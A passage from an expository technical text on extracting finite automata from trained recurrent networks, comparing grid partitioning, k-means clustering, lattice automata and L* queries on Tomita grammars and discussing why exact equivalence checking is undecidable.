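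The model ignores much of what happens in a real network, but the experiment supports its main predictions. All 103,460 pairs of hidden vectors that merged came from strings whose correct answers agree after every continuation. Pairs involving very short strings often did not merge, so the extracted automaton had many more than the two states it needed. The extra states were harmless duplicates, and a standard minimization algorithm reduced the automaton to the correct two states.

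Once every transition led to an existing state, a longer string could only revisit states that the network already handled correctly, so the network began to generalize to strings of any length. The error on long strings fell suddenly and at the same time for every length tested.

Van Rossem and Saxe then varied the amount of training data and the scale of the starting weights. All the networks fitted their training strings, but their accuracy on strings of 100 symbols jumped from 50% to 100% once there was enough data and the starting weights were small enough. Networks trained on randomly generated automata with up to seven states behaved similarly.

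"Any length" is still an extrapolation from tests on strings of up to 10,000 symbols. The extraction procedure also counted two vectors as one state if they were closer than 1% of the standard deviation of the hidden vectors. Two vectors that close will stay close on longer strings only if later updates don't amplify the difference, as with the neuron at w = 8.

### Training past a perfect score

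Two networks can have the same test scores but quite different weights. The neurons with w = 5 and w = 8 give the same answer for 24 steps, and the parity networks that memorized their training strings had the same training accuracy as those that generalized. The difference in weights can matter for extraction even if both networks are correct on long strings.

Merrill and Tsilivis compared one network at two stages of training on grammar 6. After both two and 20 passes through the training data, the network had 100% accuracy on a development set of 200-symbol strings, twice the length of the training strings. But extraction needed far fewer strings to produce the correct automaton after 20 passes than after two.

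Their method first builds a tree with one state for each string prefix, then merges states that have the same answer and nearly parallel hidden vectors. For grammars 1 to 6, the number of states left after merging tended to fall as training continued, though it sometimes jumped. The extra training had apparently compressed the hidden states, so that more strings that belonged together had similar vectors. Grammar 7 was an exception, and the method found the smallest correct automaton for it in only three of five runs.

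Merrill and Tsilivis tentatively suggest that continued training enlarges the weights, which pushes each hidden unit closer to −1 or 1. Increasing w from 5 to 8 has a similar effect on the single neuron. They also prove that their method cannot merge two different states if the hidden vectors are close enough to these extremes. For a network with 100 units and their usual similarity threshold, "close enough" means within about 3% of the vector's length.

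Mali and colleagues reported a similar benefit from longer training. They stopped some networks once validation accuracy had been 100% for five passes in a row and trained others longer. Longer training increased the number of successful extractions out of 10 from 4 to 6 for LSTMs and from 3 to 5 for plain recurrent networks.

These differences are too small to establish much on their own. If early stopping had no effect, a gap of at least two in ten in either direction would occur by chance about two times in three. Mali and colleagues also counted an extraction as a failure if it took more than 1,500 seconds. The automata from the early-stopped networks had so many states that minimizing them was very slow, so some of the failures may have been correct automata that took too long to minimize.

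Later tests gave consistent results but did not repeat the comparison between two networks with perfect scores. Muškardin and colleagues measured how often a cluster of hidden states mixed different states of the correct automaton. During training, this mixing fell as accuracy rose, with rank correlations of −0.87 for a simple recurrent network, −0.96 for an LSTM and −0.90 for a GRU. These correlations don't separate the effect of longer training from that of higher accuracy, and Muškardin and colleagues left training past convergence to future work.

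Dave and colleagues stopped training much earlier, when accuracy on validation strings passed 85%. L*, the standard query-based algorithm, extracted automata with more than 100 states from these networks for grammars 5 and 6, which need only four and three states. Clustering the hidden states produced automata with close to the correct number of states. The damage from incomplete training therefore depends on the extraction method. L* probably added states to reproduce the networks' errors, as it did with the noisy copies of DFAs, while clustering probably left many of those errors out.

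Training can affect the errors that extraction introduces. Slimi and colleagues note that methods based on hidden states assume that states with similar meanings cluster together, and training determines how well that assumption holds. After two passes of training, the grammar 6 network made no errors on its development set, so by the earlier definitions any error in its automaton on those strings would be introduced by extraction. Yet 18 more passes made the correct automaton easier to extract without changing the network's score.

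## How does grouping hidden states add errors of its own?

A network can classify every test string correctly and still yield a wrong automaton. Wang and colleagues trained two networks with nine hidden neurons, one on grammar 3 and one on grammar 4, until both scored 100% on test strings of up to 15 symbols. The extracted automata scored 93% and 98% on the same strings. Since the networks made no errors on these strings, all of the automata's errors came from extraction.

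Both automata came from grouping hidden states and treating each group as one state. Grouping is exact under a condition that *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, part of a textbook on recurrent networks, writes as

f_k(X_j) ⊆ X_i

Here X_j is a group, f_k is the network's update on the k-th symbol, and X_i is the group that the automaton's arrow points to. For each symbol, every vector in a group must lead into the same next group. If all the vectors in each group also produce the same answer, the automaton will agree with the network on strings of any length. But a group can contain infinitely many vectors, and the usual extraction methods examine only some of them.

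### Cutting the hidden space into a grid

The oldest grouping method cuts the hidden space into equal boxes. Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, call it dynamic state partitioning. It works as follows:

1. Cut each neuron's range into q equal intervals. With N neurons this makes q^N cells.
2. Take the cell that contains the starting vector as the start state.
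3. Feed the network each symbol in turn and note the cell where the new vector lands. A cell that has not come up before becomes a new state.
4. If the cell has come up before, draw an arrow to the existing state and explore no further from there.
5. Continue breadth-first, meaning all strings of one symbol, then of two, and so on, until no new cells appear.
6. Label each state with the network's answer, and merge redundant states with a standard minimization algorithm.

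In Omlin and Giles's 1996 version, as Weiss (2021) summarizes it, only the first vector to reach a cell determines where that cell's arrows go. Giles and colleagues noticed that exploring the symbols in a different order can therefore produce a different automaton from the same network.

Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, trained networks with only two hidden neurons, small enough to work through by hand. They printed the weights of one that had learned its training strings for "no 000" after 371 passes. Its neurons range from −1 to 1. If their current values are a and b, then after a 0 the first neuron moves to

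tanh(−0.567 + 1.761a + 0.815b)

and the other updates have the same form with different weights. After a long run of 1s, the hidden vector settles at about (0.98, −0.98), which can serve as the start. The table follows it through three 0s. The intervals are numbered from the lowest up, so cell (3, 1) means the third interval for the first neuron and the first for the second.

| Read so far | Hidden vector | Cell with q = 3 | Cell with q = 4 | Network's answer |
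|---|---|---|---|---|
| only 1s | (0.98, −0.98) | (3, 1) | (4, 1) | yes |
| then 0 | (0.35, −1.00) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | yes |
| then 00 | (−0.64, −0.92) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | yes |
| then 000 | (−0.99, 0.78) | (1, 3) | (1, 4) | no |

With q = 4, the four vectors lie in four different cells. A 1 takes the second vector to (0.96, −0.94) and the third to (0.88, −0.65), both in the start cell. A 0 takes the fourth vector to (−0.93, 0.99) and a 1 takes it to (−0.55, 0.97), both in its own cell. These transitions reach no new cells, so the search ends with the four-state "no 000" automaton from the first section.

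With q = 3, extraction fails at the first 0. The first neuron moves only to 0.35, which is still above the upper cut at 0.33, so the new vector stays in the start cell. A 1 also leads back to that cell, so exploration ends with a single state that accepts every string. This automaton would be right on 75% of five-symbol strings and 49% of ten-symbol strings, even though the network distinguishes 0, 00 and 000.

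A finer grid can instead split one state into several, which is harmless as long as every piece has the right arrows. With q = 5, (−0.99, 0.78) and (−0.55, 0.97) fall into different cells, so the rejecting state splits in two. Both halves reject and neither has an arrow leading out of the pair, so minimization merges them again.

### When the first vector stands for all the others

Even the correct automaton extracted with q = 4 does not always match this network. The network should reject every string made of 000 followed by repetitions of 10, and at first it does. But according to the printed weights, each repetition raises the first neuron's value, which starts at −0.55, by at least 0.005, and after about 25 repetitions the network accepts. The method missed this drift because it checked only the first vector in the cell, which led back into the cell on both symbols. The automaton therefore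 rejects these strings correctly, but the method did not detect the network's error.

The same shortcut introduces errors if the target language depends on slow movement of the hidden state. The neuron with w = 5 from the previous section kept its bit for 24 steps and then lost it. If the target language were "at most 24 symbols", that neuron would recognize it perfectly. But a grid with q = 10 puts the neuron's second and third values, 0.89 and 0.85, in the same cell, so the extracted automaton loops in that cell and accepts strings of any length.

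Nobody knows the best q in advance. Giles and colleagues suggest trying several values on several networks and choosing the smallest automaton that keeps appearing. They tested this on a randomly generated language they had not looked at, whose smallest DFA has ten states. Three of their four networks learned the training strings. The correct automaton appeared with q = 2 for one network and with q = 2, 3 and 4 for another. The other values of q gave automata that all differed and usually had more than 100 states.

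That rule is sensible for grouping errors, because they tend to change with the grid while the network's language does not. It does not protect against errors the automaton inherits from the network.

### Clusters and majority votes

Grids become impractical for large networks. With 100 neurons, even q = 2 gives about 10^30 cells. The network visits only some of them, but that can still be far too many to explore. Weiss and colleagues point out that the 1996 experiments used networks with 8 hidden values, while current networks can have hundreds or thousands.

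K-means clustering avoids the grid by grouping only the hidden vectors that the network produces. The experimenter runs the network on many strings, records the vector after every symbol, and chooses a number of groups, K. The algorithm places K centers among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearest center, moves each center to the mean of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the groups barely change.

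To define transitions between clusters, Wang and colleagues count, for each cluster and symbol, how often the next vector fell into each cluster, including the same one. They keep the most frequent transition and discard the rest, then minimize the automaton as before. This prevents one odd vector from determining a whole group's behavior, which can happen in the grid method. But it can also discard a rare transition that is essential.

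Wang and colleagues describe how grouping hidden states can make a network look nondeterministic, meaning that the same state and symbol can have different results, even though every one of its updates is fully determined. Suppose that on some symbol the network always moves from cluster S1 to S3 and from S2 to S4. If K, the number of clusters, is too small, clustering may merge S1 and S2, and the network will then seem to move from the merged cluster sometimes to S3 and sometimes to S4.

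The "no 000" language shows how the vote can then cause an error. Suppose a perfect network produces four tight clusters but K is 3, so q1 (one 0 so far) and q2 (two 0s) share a group. On another 0, a vector from q1 stays in the group and a vector from q2 moves to the rejecting state q3. In long random strings, q1 occurs about twice as often as q2, because only half the visits to q1 continue with a 0. The vote is therefore about two to one for staying, so the automaton loses its arrow to q3 and accepts every string.

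A different set of strings could reverse the vote. The automaton would then reject every string that contains 00, which is also wrong. Collecting more strings cannot help, because the merged group needs two different arrows on the same symbol and a DFA allows only one.

### How often clustering succeeds

Wang and colleagues measured how much the choice of K matters. For each Tomita grammar, they trained ten networks and ran the extraction on each network with every K from 3 to 15, for 130 extractions per grammar. Every network reached 100% accuracy on the test strings of 3 to 15 symbols. They counted an extraction as a success only if the automaton also reached 100%.

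The success rate averaged 75% over the seven grammars, ranging from 50% on grammar 3 to 100% on grammar 1. Since the networks made no errors on the test strings, grouping the hidden states must have caused the failures.

Small K explains many of these failures. The correct DFA for grammar 3 has five states, but the extracted automata had six because they needed an extra state to reflect the lack of training strings shorter than three symbols. If six groups are necessary, the 30 extractions with K = 3, 4 or 5 could not have succeeded. Of the other 100 extractions, 65 succeeded, so about a third failed even with enough groups. For grammar 7, where the automata had seven states, K was too small for success in 40 of the 130 extractions.

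Having as many groups as states is apparently not enough. Except on grammars 1 and 2, accuracy was low and varied widely when K was below 8. K-means favors compact groups and doesn't necessarily place one center in each region that matters. It can place two centers in a large, spread-out cluster and only one between two small neighboring clusters. Extra groups leave room for such mistakes, and minimization removes the duplicates afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that increasing K beyond a certain point brought little improvement and required more computation.

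The 75% therefore partly reflects the experiment's design. Starting at K = 8 would have given a higher rate from the same networks. Network size also matters. On grammar 3, networks with more than 20 hidden neurons gave the correct automaton for most values of K, while smaller ones did so only for a narrow range.

### Kolen's objection

Kolen (1993) argued in *Fool's Gold* that these problems can arise even when q or K is chosen well. A recurrent network is a continuous system, and measuring it in discrete steps can produce a finite machine that does not exist in the network.

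One of his examples uses a single number between 0 and 1. Each step doubles the number and drops its whole part, and an observer writes A if the result is below 1/3, B if it is in the middle third, and C if it is higher. Both 0.1 and 0.3 count as A, but 0.1 leads to 0.2, which is also A, while 0.3 leads to 0.6, which is B. So A can be followed by either A or B, even though the rule is deterministic. Narrower intervals only postpone the problem, because the distance between two nearby values doubles at each step. Values that differ by 0.001 are about half the range apart after nine steps.

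Kolen then showed the same behavior in a network with three hidden neurons. He started it from 1,000 vectors inside a ball of radius 0.01. Their outputs first differed at step 7, and by step 50 the vectors had spread over the whole region that the hidden state can occupy. No finite grid satisfies the condition for exact grouping in such a network.

Kolen's second argument is that the researcher's bias determines whether a system is equivalent to a finite automaton. In his example, an observer watches a dot on a spinning wheel and notes at regular intervals whether it is on the left or the right. Pooling the records from wheels of many speeds gives a context-free language, which is more complex than a regular language. If the observer uses three regions instead of two, the same wheels give a context-sensitive language, which is more complex still.

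That conclusion is too strong for a network that classifies strings. Unlike the wheel, which has no language until somebody chooses the regions, a trained network already accepts or rejects every string before anyone groups its hidden states, so its language is fixed. A bad grouping can misrepresent that language but cannot change it. Kolen also allows that the network's actual dynamics may not matter if the network is only a step towards designing an automaton and will be thrown away afterwards.

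### Networks whose language is not regular

The first argument still holds, and Blair and Pollack found trained networks to which something like it applies. They grouped vectors by behavior instead of position. Their method starts with two groups, the vectors that the network accepts and those it rejects. It then repeatedly splits any group whose members lead to different groups on the same symbol. If the splitting ends, the condition for exact grouping holds, and they prove that the automaton reproduces the network exactly. If it never ends, the network's language is not regular.

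A computer cannot track every possible hidden vector, so the vectors were rounded to the points of a lattice. The splitting then always ends, but on a finer lattice the number of states should stay the same if the language is regular and grow rapidly if it is not.

| Grammar | Smallest correct DFA | States, 200 × 200 lattice | States, 500 × 500 lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 341 | 881 |
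| 3 | 5 | 272 | 808 |
| 4 | 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 |
| 4, trained longer | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 21 | 7 |
| 6 | 3 | 7,123 | 39,200 |
| 6, trained longer | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 264 | 806 |

By this test, five of the seven networks had learned all their training strings with a non-regular language. Two of these languages later became regular, but those of the networks for grammars 2, 3 and 7 did not, even after 10,000 passes. Blair and Pollack suggest that a non-regular language can be easier for a small network to fit when there are few training strings, as there were here. They expect such cases to be less common with larger training sets.

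An automaton extracted from one of these non-regular networks must disagree with it somewhere. A coarse grid can still produce a small, plausible automaton from such a network, as q = 4 did above. Extraction from the same network on the 500 × 500 lattice produced automata with up to 2,564 states.

One training pass later, after a change of only 0.004 in the weights, the same analysis gave the correct four-state automaton, and Blair and Pollack concluded that the network had become regular. But rounding to the lattice may have hidden a remaining drift. With the weights they print for the later pass, each repetition of 10 after 000 still moves the first neuron's value by about 0.0025. The lattice points are 0.004 apart, so rounding can cancel steps this small. If it did, the real network would still accept a long enough string of this kind, and the 372nd pass would only mark the point where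 the drift became too slow to show up on the lattice. Blair and Pollack call their test strong evidence, not a proof, and more training may have stopped the drift.

Their network for grammar 5 poses a different problem for clustering. Its hidden vectors look scattered, with no obvious clusters, yet splitting them by behavior gave seven states, close to the correct four. The distance between two vectors need not reflect how similarly they behave. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici also extract machines from a network's behavior, without regard to its weights or layout.

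### How far the reply to Kolen reaches

Wang and colleagues ran 130 extractions per grammar, partly to answer Kolen. Each of the ten networks had its own random starting vector of values between 0 and 1. All ten learned their grammar, and the automata were accurate and varied little when K was large enough. Wang and colleagues conclude that extraction is very insensitive to the initial conditions of the hidden layer.

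Kolen's claim is about whether two nearby vectors in one trained network move apart as it reads the same symbols. Wang and colleagues tested something slightly different. They chose the starting vector before training and let the weights adapt to it, and showed that training can reach an extractable solution from many starting points. They did not disturb the hidden state of a trained network. Oliva and Lago-Fernández did, and found that the disturbed states returned to their clusters, though they had trained their networks with noise.

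Still, the successes are indirect evidence against Kolen's argument. If training on these grammars usually produced networks as unstable as his, clustering could hardly have recovered the exact automaton in three out of four extractions. He built his three-neuron network as a demonstration and did not train it on any language.

According to Blair and Pollack, Casey proved in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* (1996) that if a network robustly behaves as a finite automaton, the grid method will find that automaton once the grid is fine enough. "Robustly" means, roughly, that small disturbances don't disrupt this behavior. Such a network must keep a separate region of its hidden space for each state of the automaton. Casey's *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* repairs the proof of a related result, that a network with noise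 in its hidden state can reliably recognize only regular languages.

So Kolen's objection applies mainly to networks whose hidden states drift, because in a stable network a better grid or a larger K removes the errors that grouping introduces. Networks that drift are also the most likely to be wrong on long strings, and a tidy automaton extracted from one may hide those errors.

### Lattice automata

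The methods so far assume a small alphabet, but many networks read measurements, and two measurements are rarely exactly equal. Slimi and colleagues therefore label the arrows with intervals of numbers and call the result an interval lattice automaton. In their version of grammar 4, for example, the network reads numbers between −10 and 10 and must reject any sequence with three negative numbers in a row, so one arrow can stand for all the negative numbers.

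They adapt Merrill and Tsilivis's method of building a tree of states and merging similar ones. Inputs from the same interval follow the same branch, and each state stores a box, made up of the smallest range for each neuron that covers its values in all the hidden vectors seen at that state. They compare states by the centers of their boxes and give each merged state a box large enough to cover both originals.

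The user still has to choose the intervals. If two recorded sequences pass through the same intervals but the network gives them different answers, the intervals are too wide, and the user can try narrower ones.

When recorded transitions conflict, a merged state also keeps all of them instead of only the most common one. The automaton accepts a sequence if any path for that sequence ends in an accepting state, so it accepts every recorded sequence that the network accepts. But it can also accept sequences that the network rejects, and it can wrongly reject sequences unlike any in the recordings.

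Keeping every arrow doesn't undo a bad merger. In the "no 000" example, the group containing q1 and q2 would have two arrows on 0, one back to itself and one to q3. Every string could take a path that avoids q3, so the automaton would accept every string, as it did after the majority vote.

No such merger occurred in the reported tests. On the Tomita grammars, the automata had 100% fidelity, with no false acceptances or false rejections. Each had the correct number of states, between one and four, if a missing arrow means rejection. The results were the same for the numerical versions of the seven languages. Slimi and colleagues say these figures replace those in the workshop version of the paper, after they corrected programming errors in merging, minimization and network training. Bugs in the extraction code can also make an automaton wrong when the network is right.

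The networks in these tests made hardly any errors and the languages were very simple, so perfect fidelity is good evidence that the corrected method works on well-trained networks, but little evidence of how it would work on a network that drifts or has learned a non-regular language.

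## What does questioning the network reveal, and what does it miss?

Grouping methods fix which hidden states count as the same before they build the automaton. Query-based methods instead run the network on chosen strings and add a state only when the network's outputs require one. The usual algorithm is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987 and Weiss and colleagues applied to trained recurrent networks thirty years later.

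### How L* works

L* learns a regular language by making two kinds of query to a "teacher". In a membership query, L* submits a string, and the teacher replies whether it is in the language. In an equivalence query, L* submits an automaton, and the teacher either accepts it or returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton gets wrong.

L* keeps the replies in an observation table. Each row stands for a beginning of a string and each column for an ending, and each cell holds the reply for the two joined together. If two beginnings have different rows, some ending separates them, so they need different states. This is the Myhill-Nerode test from the first section, applied to a few endings instead of all of them.

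Take Tomita grammar 1, "only 1s", which needs two states. Suppose that the teacher is a network that learned it imperfectly and rejects a string only if there is a 0 among its last two symbols. It is right about 111 and 10, but it wrongly accepts 011. The run goes like this:

1. L* starts with a single column, the empty ending, and queries the empty string, 0 and 1. The replies are yes, no and yes. The reply for 0 differs from the one for the empty string, so 0 gets its own state.
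2. To find the arrows out of that state, L* queries 00 and 01. Both replies are no, so both arrows lead back to it.
3. Every arrow now has a destination, and L* proposes its first automaton. The start state accepts and stays put on a 1, and a 0 leads to a rejecting state with no way out. This is the correct automaton for "only 1s".
4. The teacher returns 011, which the network accepts and the automaton rejects.
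5. The automaton treats 0 and 01 as the same state. But adding a 1 to them gives 01, which the network rejects, and 011, which it accepts. L* therefore adds the ending 1 as a second column.

| Beginning | Nothing added | 1 added |
|---|---|---|
| empty string | yes | yes |
| 0 | no | no |
| 01 | no | yes |

6. The beginning 01 now has a row of its own and becomes a third state. Further queries show that a 0 leads from it to the second state and a 1 leads back to the start. The new automaton agrees with the network on every string, and the run ends.

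If the teacher had answered according to the real language, the run would have ended at step 3 with a correct automaton. Instead, L* recorded the network's wrong answer for 011 in its table and replaced the correct automaton with one that is faithful to the network. The network and the final automaton are wrong on the same 255 of the 1,024 strings of ten symbols. The automaton inherited all of these errors from the network, so a better extraction method would have reproduced them.

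### Comparing a proposal with the hidden states

Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the string. Equivalence queries are harder, so Weiss and colleagues approximate them by building a second, rough automaton from the network's hidden states and comparing it with the proposed automaton.

The rough automaton comes from the grid-style exploration of the previous section, except that the groups can change along the way. At first, a single group covers the whole hidden space. The method then follows the same strings through the network, the groups and the proposed automaton, and stops exploring wherever it reaches a group it has already visited. Two kinds of conflict can come up:

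- The network and the proposal give different answers on a string. That string goes to L* as a counterexample.
- Two strings, w1 and w2, lead to the same group but to different states of the proposal. L* always proposes a minimal automaton, so some ending s separates those two states. The method runs the network on w1 followed by s and on w2 followed by s. If the proposal is wrong about either, L* gets a counterexample. If it is right about both, the group mixes hidden states that behave differently, and the method splits it.

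Each ordinary split adds just one group. The method places each split with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that keeps the boundary far from the vectors on both sides. When no conflict is left, the method accepts the proposal.

Every counterexample found this way is real, because it has been checked against the network. The network's outputs also distinguish every state of the automaton from the others, so the automaton never has more states than the smallest one for the network's language. Its transitions can still be wrong, since L* bases them only on the endings in its table. The greater risk is that the automaton has too few states.

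The grammar 1 example shows how that can happen. At step 3, the single group contains the hidden vectors for the empty string and for 0. The proposal assigns those two strings to different states and classifies both correctly, so the group splits. If the vector for 01 is then in the same group as the vector for 0, there is no conflict, because the proposal also puts 01 and 0 in one state. Exploration would stop at 01, one symbol short of 011, and the method would accept the correct two-state automaton without detecting that the network accepts 011.

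Weiss and colleagues use two safeguards against stopping this early. The initial split cuts the hidden space along ten dimensions at once, which can produce up to 1,024 groups. Before the method accepts a proposal, it also tries extra strings, either two short examples or, for small random languages, 100 random strings of up to ten symbols.

### Networks that learned a small language

To test the method, Weiss and colleagues generated 30 random automata with five or ten states and trained six networks on each, 180 in all. They limited each extraction to 30 seconds. They then repeated the extraction without the safeguards, and again with k-means clustering, keeping the best of seven cluster counts. The table shows the results for the ten-state languages over three symbols. Each row is an average over ten networks, and the last three columns give fidelity on random strings of 100 symbols.

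| Network and hidden size | Network accuracy | States found by L* | L* | L* without safeguards | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 50 | 91% | 67.8 | 88% | 65% | 65% |
| LSTM, 100 | 99% | 23.4 | 99% | 57% | 75% |
| LSTM, 500 | 100% | 10.0 | 100% | 54% | 89% |
| GRU, 50 | 94% | 76.2 | 92% | 54% | 84% |
| GRU, 100 | 100% | 23.3 | 100% | 54% | 94% |
| GRU, 500 | 100% | 10.0 | 100% | 59% | 99% |

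The LSTMs with 500 units made no errors on their test strings, and the full method reproduced them perfectly. Without the safeguards, the automata extracted from the same networks were hardly better than guessing. They had about two states on average, and in most cases the check had accepted the first proposal. Extraction caused these failures, as well as the loss of 11 percentage points with k-means on the same networks. K-means did much better on GRUs than on LSTMs, a difference that Weiss and colleagues call curious but do not explain.

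The number of states can also reveal a fault in the network. The GRUs with 100 units had a test accuracy that rounds to 100%, but their automata averaged 23.3 states when the target needs only ten. L* never uses more states than the network's language needs, so at least one of these networks must have learned a language other than its target. Its observation table must contain a wrong answer, because correct answers produce at most ten different rows.

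The 2018 experiments gave similar results, and Weiss and colleagues report fidelity of generally over 99% for networks that correspond to small automata. Of their 54 extractions from random languages, one stopped too early with two states for a five-state language, and another ran out of time with nine states for a ten-state language. If the other automata in their groups of three matched their networks perfectly, these two matched theirs on only about 79% and 77% of ten-symbol strings. Both networks had scored 99.9% or better on a test, so extraction caused the missing states.

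### Perfect scores and misclassified strings

Weiss and colleagues also extracted automata from five other networks, all of which had scored 100% on their training strings. Three had learned regular languages and also scored 100% on 2,000 test strings. One of these recognized the simple email addresses from the first section. Another accepted strings of letters and digits in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, each at least once. The third accepted simple lists in square brackets, with commas between the items. The other two networks learned balanced parentheses, with letters allowed anywhere.

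A counterexample shows only that the network and the currently proposed automaton disagree. Comparing it with the target language shows which one is wrong. The table sorts the counterexamples that Weiss and colleagues list, excluding the examples they supplied at the start. Each extraction had a 400-second time limit, and fidelity is measured on the training strings.

| Network | Counterexamples | Network wrong | Proposal wrong | States | Fidelity |
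|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses, LSTM | 7 | 3 | 4 | 134 | near chance |
| Digits in order, LSTM | 14 | 5 | 9 | 118 | 100% |
| Lists, GRU | 13 | 8 | 5 | 441 | 100% |
| Parentheses, GRU | 10 | 1 | 9 | not given | 99.98% |
| Parentheses, LSTM | 9 | 0 | 9 | not given | 99.98% |

The digit network is the clearest case of a network's error causing L* to replace a correct automaton. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the correct automaton, which has seven states. After another 85 seconds, the check found that the network wrongly accepts "aca11", which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. L* had to revise its proposal, but the error followed no simple rule. The network also accepted "blw11" and "pgl11" but rejected "dnm11" and "hu11". Each revision seems to have applied the exception too widely, and the next counterexample often corrected it.

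The final automaton had 118 states and agreed with the network on all 20,000 training strings. It also agreed on over 99.9% of random strings of every length tested, but random strings almost never belong to the language, as with grammar 1, so that figure means little. The training strings are a better test because half of them belong to the language. Agreement on them suggests that extraction worked and that the extra states came from the network. Similarly, the list network accepted lists with no closing bracket, and its automaton grew to 441 states.

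The email network is harder to judge. It accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign, so it had certainly generalized wrongly. The published rule requires an address to start with a letter, but one of the supplied positive examples is "0@m.com", so the rule used in training was probably a little different, though the three strings are wrong either way. After 178 seconds, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states that did little better than guessing on the training set. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network's behavior was too complicated for any small automaton to capture.

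That cannot explain the failure on the training strings, though it may be true of the network's behavior on all strings. The network classified every training string correctly, so the correct 13-state automaton for email addresses would have matched it on all of them. The 134-state automaton's errors on the training set are therefore introduced errors. They probably arose because L* was fitting the network's erratic answers on strings that look nothing like addresses, much as it did with the noisy copies of automata in the second section.

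K-means did no better on this network. With up to 100 clusters, it returned an automaton that rejects every string. When Weiss and colleagues tested random strings for 400 seconds instead of using their equivalence check, they found only the counterexample they had supplied.

### Balanced parentheses

Balanced parentheses are not a regular language, so no finite automaton can classify every string correctly. Each proposed automaton handled parentheses nested up to some depth, and the next counterexample usually raised that limit by one level. Both extracted automata reached a depth of eight, while the training strings had nesting up to 11 levels deep.

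Each automaton disagreed with its network on about nine of some 44,700 training strings. The networks were right about all of these strings, so the disagreements are errors introduced by extraction. Most of them probably come from strings nested too deeply for the automaton, and a better equivalence check would not remove that limit.

The GRU's second-to-last counterexample was a string with unbalanced parentheses that the network wrongly accepted. The automaton that L* built next no longer described balanced parentheses to any depth. Weiss and colleagues think the network had overfitted to its most deeply nested training strings.

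The LSTM's extraction timed out while L* was working on a revision. The network had classified all nine counterexamples correctly, accepting eight balanced strings and rejecting "))". A perfect network would also have caused a timeout, because L* would always find a deeper level to add, so this timeout is not evidence against the network or the extraction method.

The method of searching for counterexamples also matters for these networks. When random strings replaced the hidden-state comparison, the automata matched the same networks on only 87% and 94% of the training strings, and reached depths of two and three. Random strings over 28 symbols are rarely both nested and balanced, and finding one useful example took up to 231 seconds, compared with at most 14 seconds for the hidden-state comparison. Yet random strings had been enough to recover all seven Tomita grammars, so success on the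 standard test set is weak evidence of how a check will perform elsewhere.

### Why no general check can be exact

A better equivalence check could catch more disagreements, but no check can be exact for every network. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network of a simple kind, whether the network accepts at least one string. A network accepts no strings exactly when it is equivalent to a one-state automaton that rejects everything, so an algorithm that could always check equivalence could also decide this.

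The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle that no algorithm can solve in general. Each letter of an alphabet stands for two binary words, an upper and a lower one. The question is whether some string of letters makes the joined upper words identical to the joined lower words. The proof turns this puzzle into a network in four steps:

1. Write each of the two joined words backwards after a binary point, which gives two numbers u and v between 0 and 1. The proof first adjusts the puzzle so that every word begins with 1, and then u = v only if the joined words are identical.
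2. Build an automaton that moves at random and accepts the string with probability p = (u + 1 − v)/2. This equals 1/2 exactly when u = v.
3. Build a second random automaton that accepts with probability p(1 − p). This product is never above 1/4 and reaches 1/4 only at p = 1/2. So the puzzle has a solution if and only if some string has an acceptance probability of at least 1/4.
4. Build a recurrent network that calculates this probability and accepts if it is at least 1/4.

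The network in the last step has one hidden unit for each state of the random automaton, and the unit's value is the probability of being in that state. After each letter, the values change to

h(t) = ReLU(P h(t−1) + C x(t) − 1)

Here P contains the transition probabilities, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The construction first arranges the states so that each can be entered on only one letter. C x(t) is 1 for the units that belong to the letter just read, which cancels the −1. It is 0 for all other units, so their values drop to 0. The network accepts a string if and only if it solves the puzzle.

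The result depends on unlimited precision, because u and v gain digits with every letter. A real computer stores a fixed number of digits. A network with 100 hidden values of 32 bits each has at most 2^3200 hidden states, or about 10^963, so it is a finite automaton. An exact check is therefore possible in principle, but it would take far too long. Similarly, Bollig sets the exercise of proving that the question becomes decidable when each hidden unit can output only 0 or 1.

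The proof also covers only networks with ReLU units, while the experiments above used LSTMs and GRUs. It concerns an algorithm that works for every network, so it leaves open whether someone could prove equivalence for a particular trained network.

Marzouk proves his undecidability result for networks that assign probabilities to strings by building a network that simulates an arbitrary computer program, with one hidden unit that stays at 0 unless the program stops. Checking whether this network matches a one-state probabilistic automaton would show whether the program ever stops, which no algorithm can decide in general. He also derives that no algorithm can compute the exact distance between such a network and an automaton. So for these networks, one can estimate the disagreement over all strings, called d in the second section, but not always calculate it.

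It is easier to show that the network and the automaton differ than to show that they are equivalent. Running both on all strings in order of length will eventually reach any string on which they differ. If there is no such string, the search never ends and never proves that they are equivalent.

### What a stopped extraction leaves unknown

When a network is the teacher, L* can stop because the check accepts a proposed automaton or because time runs out. Weiss and colleagues point out that acceptance does not guarantee that the automaton is equivalent to the network. Testing extra random strings reduces this uncertainty only a little. If 100 random strings show no disagreement, one can be 95% confident that the automaton and the network differ on less than about 3% of strings drawn in the same way, or about 0.3% if 1,000 strings show none. These limits don't apply to longer strings or to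 strings that rarely appear in random samples, such as email addresses.

The meaning of a timeout depends on which step it interrupts. If time runs out while L* is revising its automaton, the method returns the previous proposal, which is already known to be wrong about at least one string, as with the 134-state email automaton. If time runs out during the equivalence check, the check may not have found any disagreement between the automaton and the network. In 2018, extraction reached the 30-second limit for all three 500-unit GRUs that learned ten-state languages, yet each automaton had ten states and agreed with its network on about 99.9% of strings or more. Those timeouts probably occurred because checking a large network is slow.

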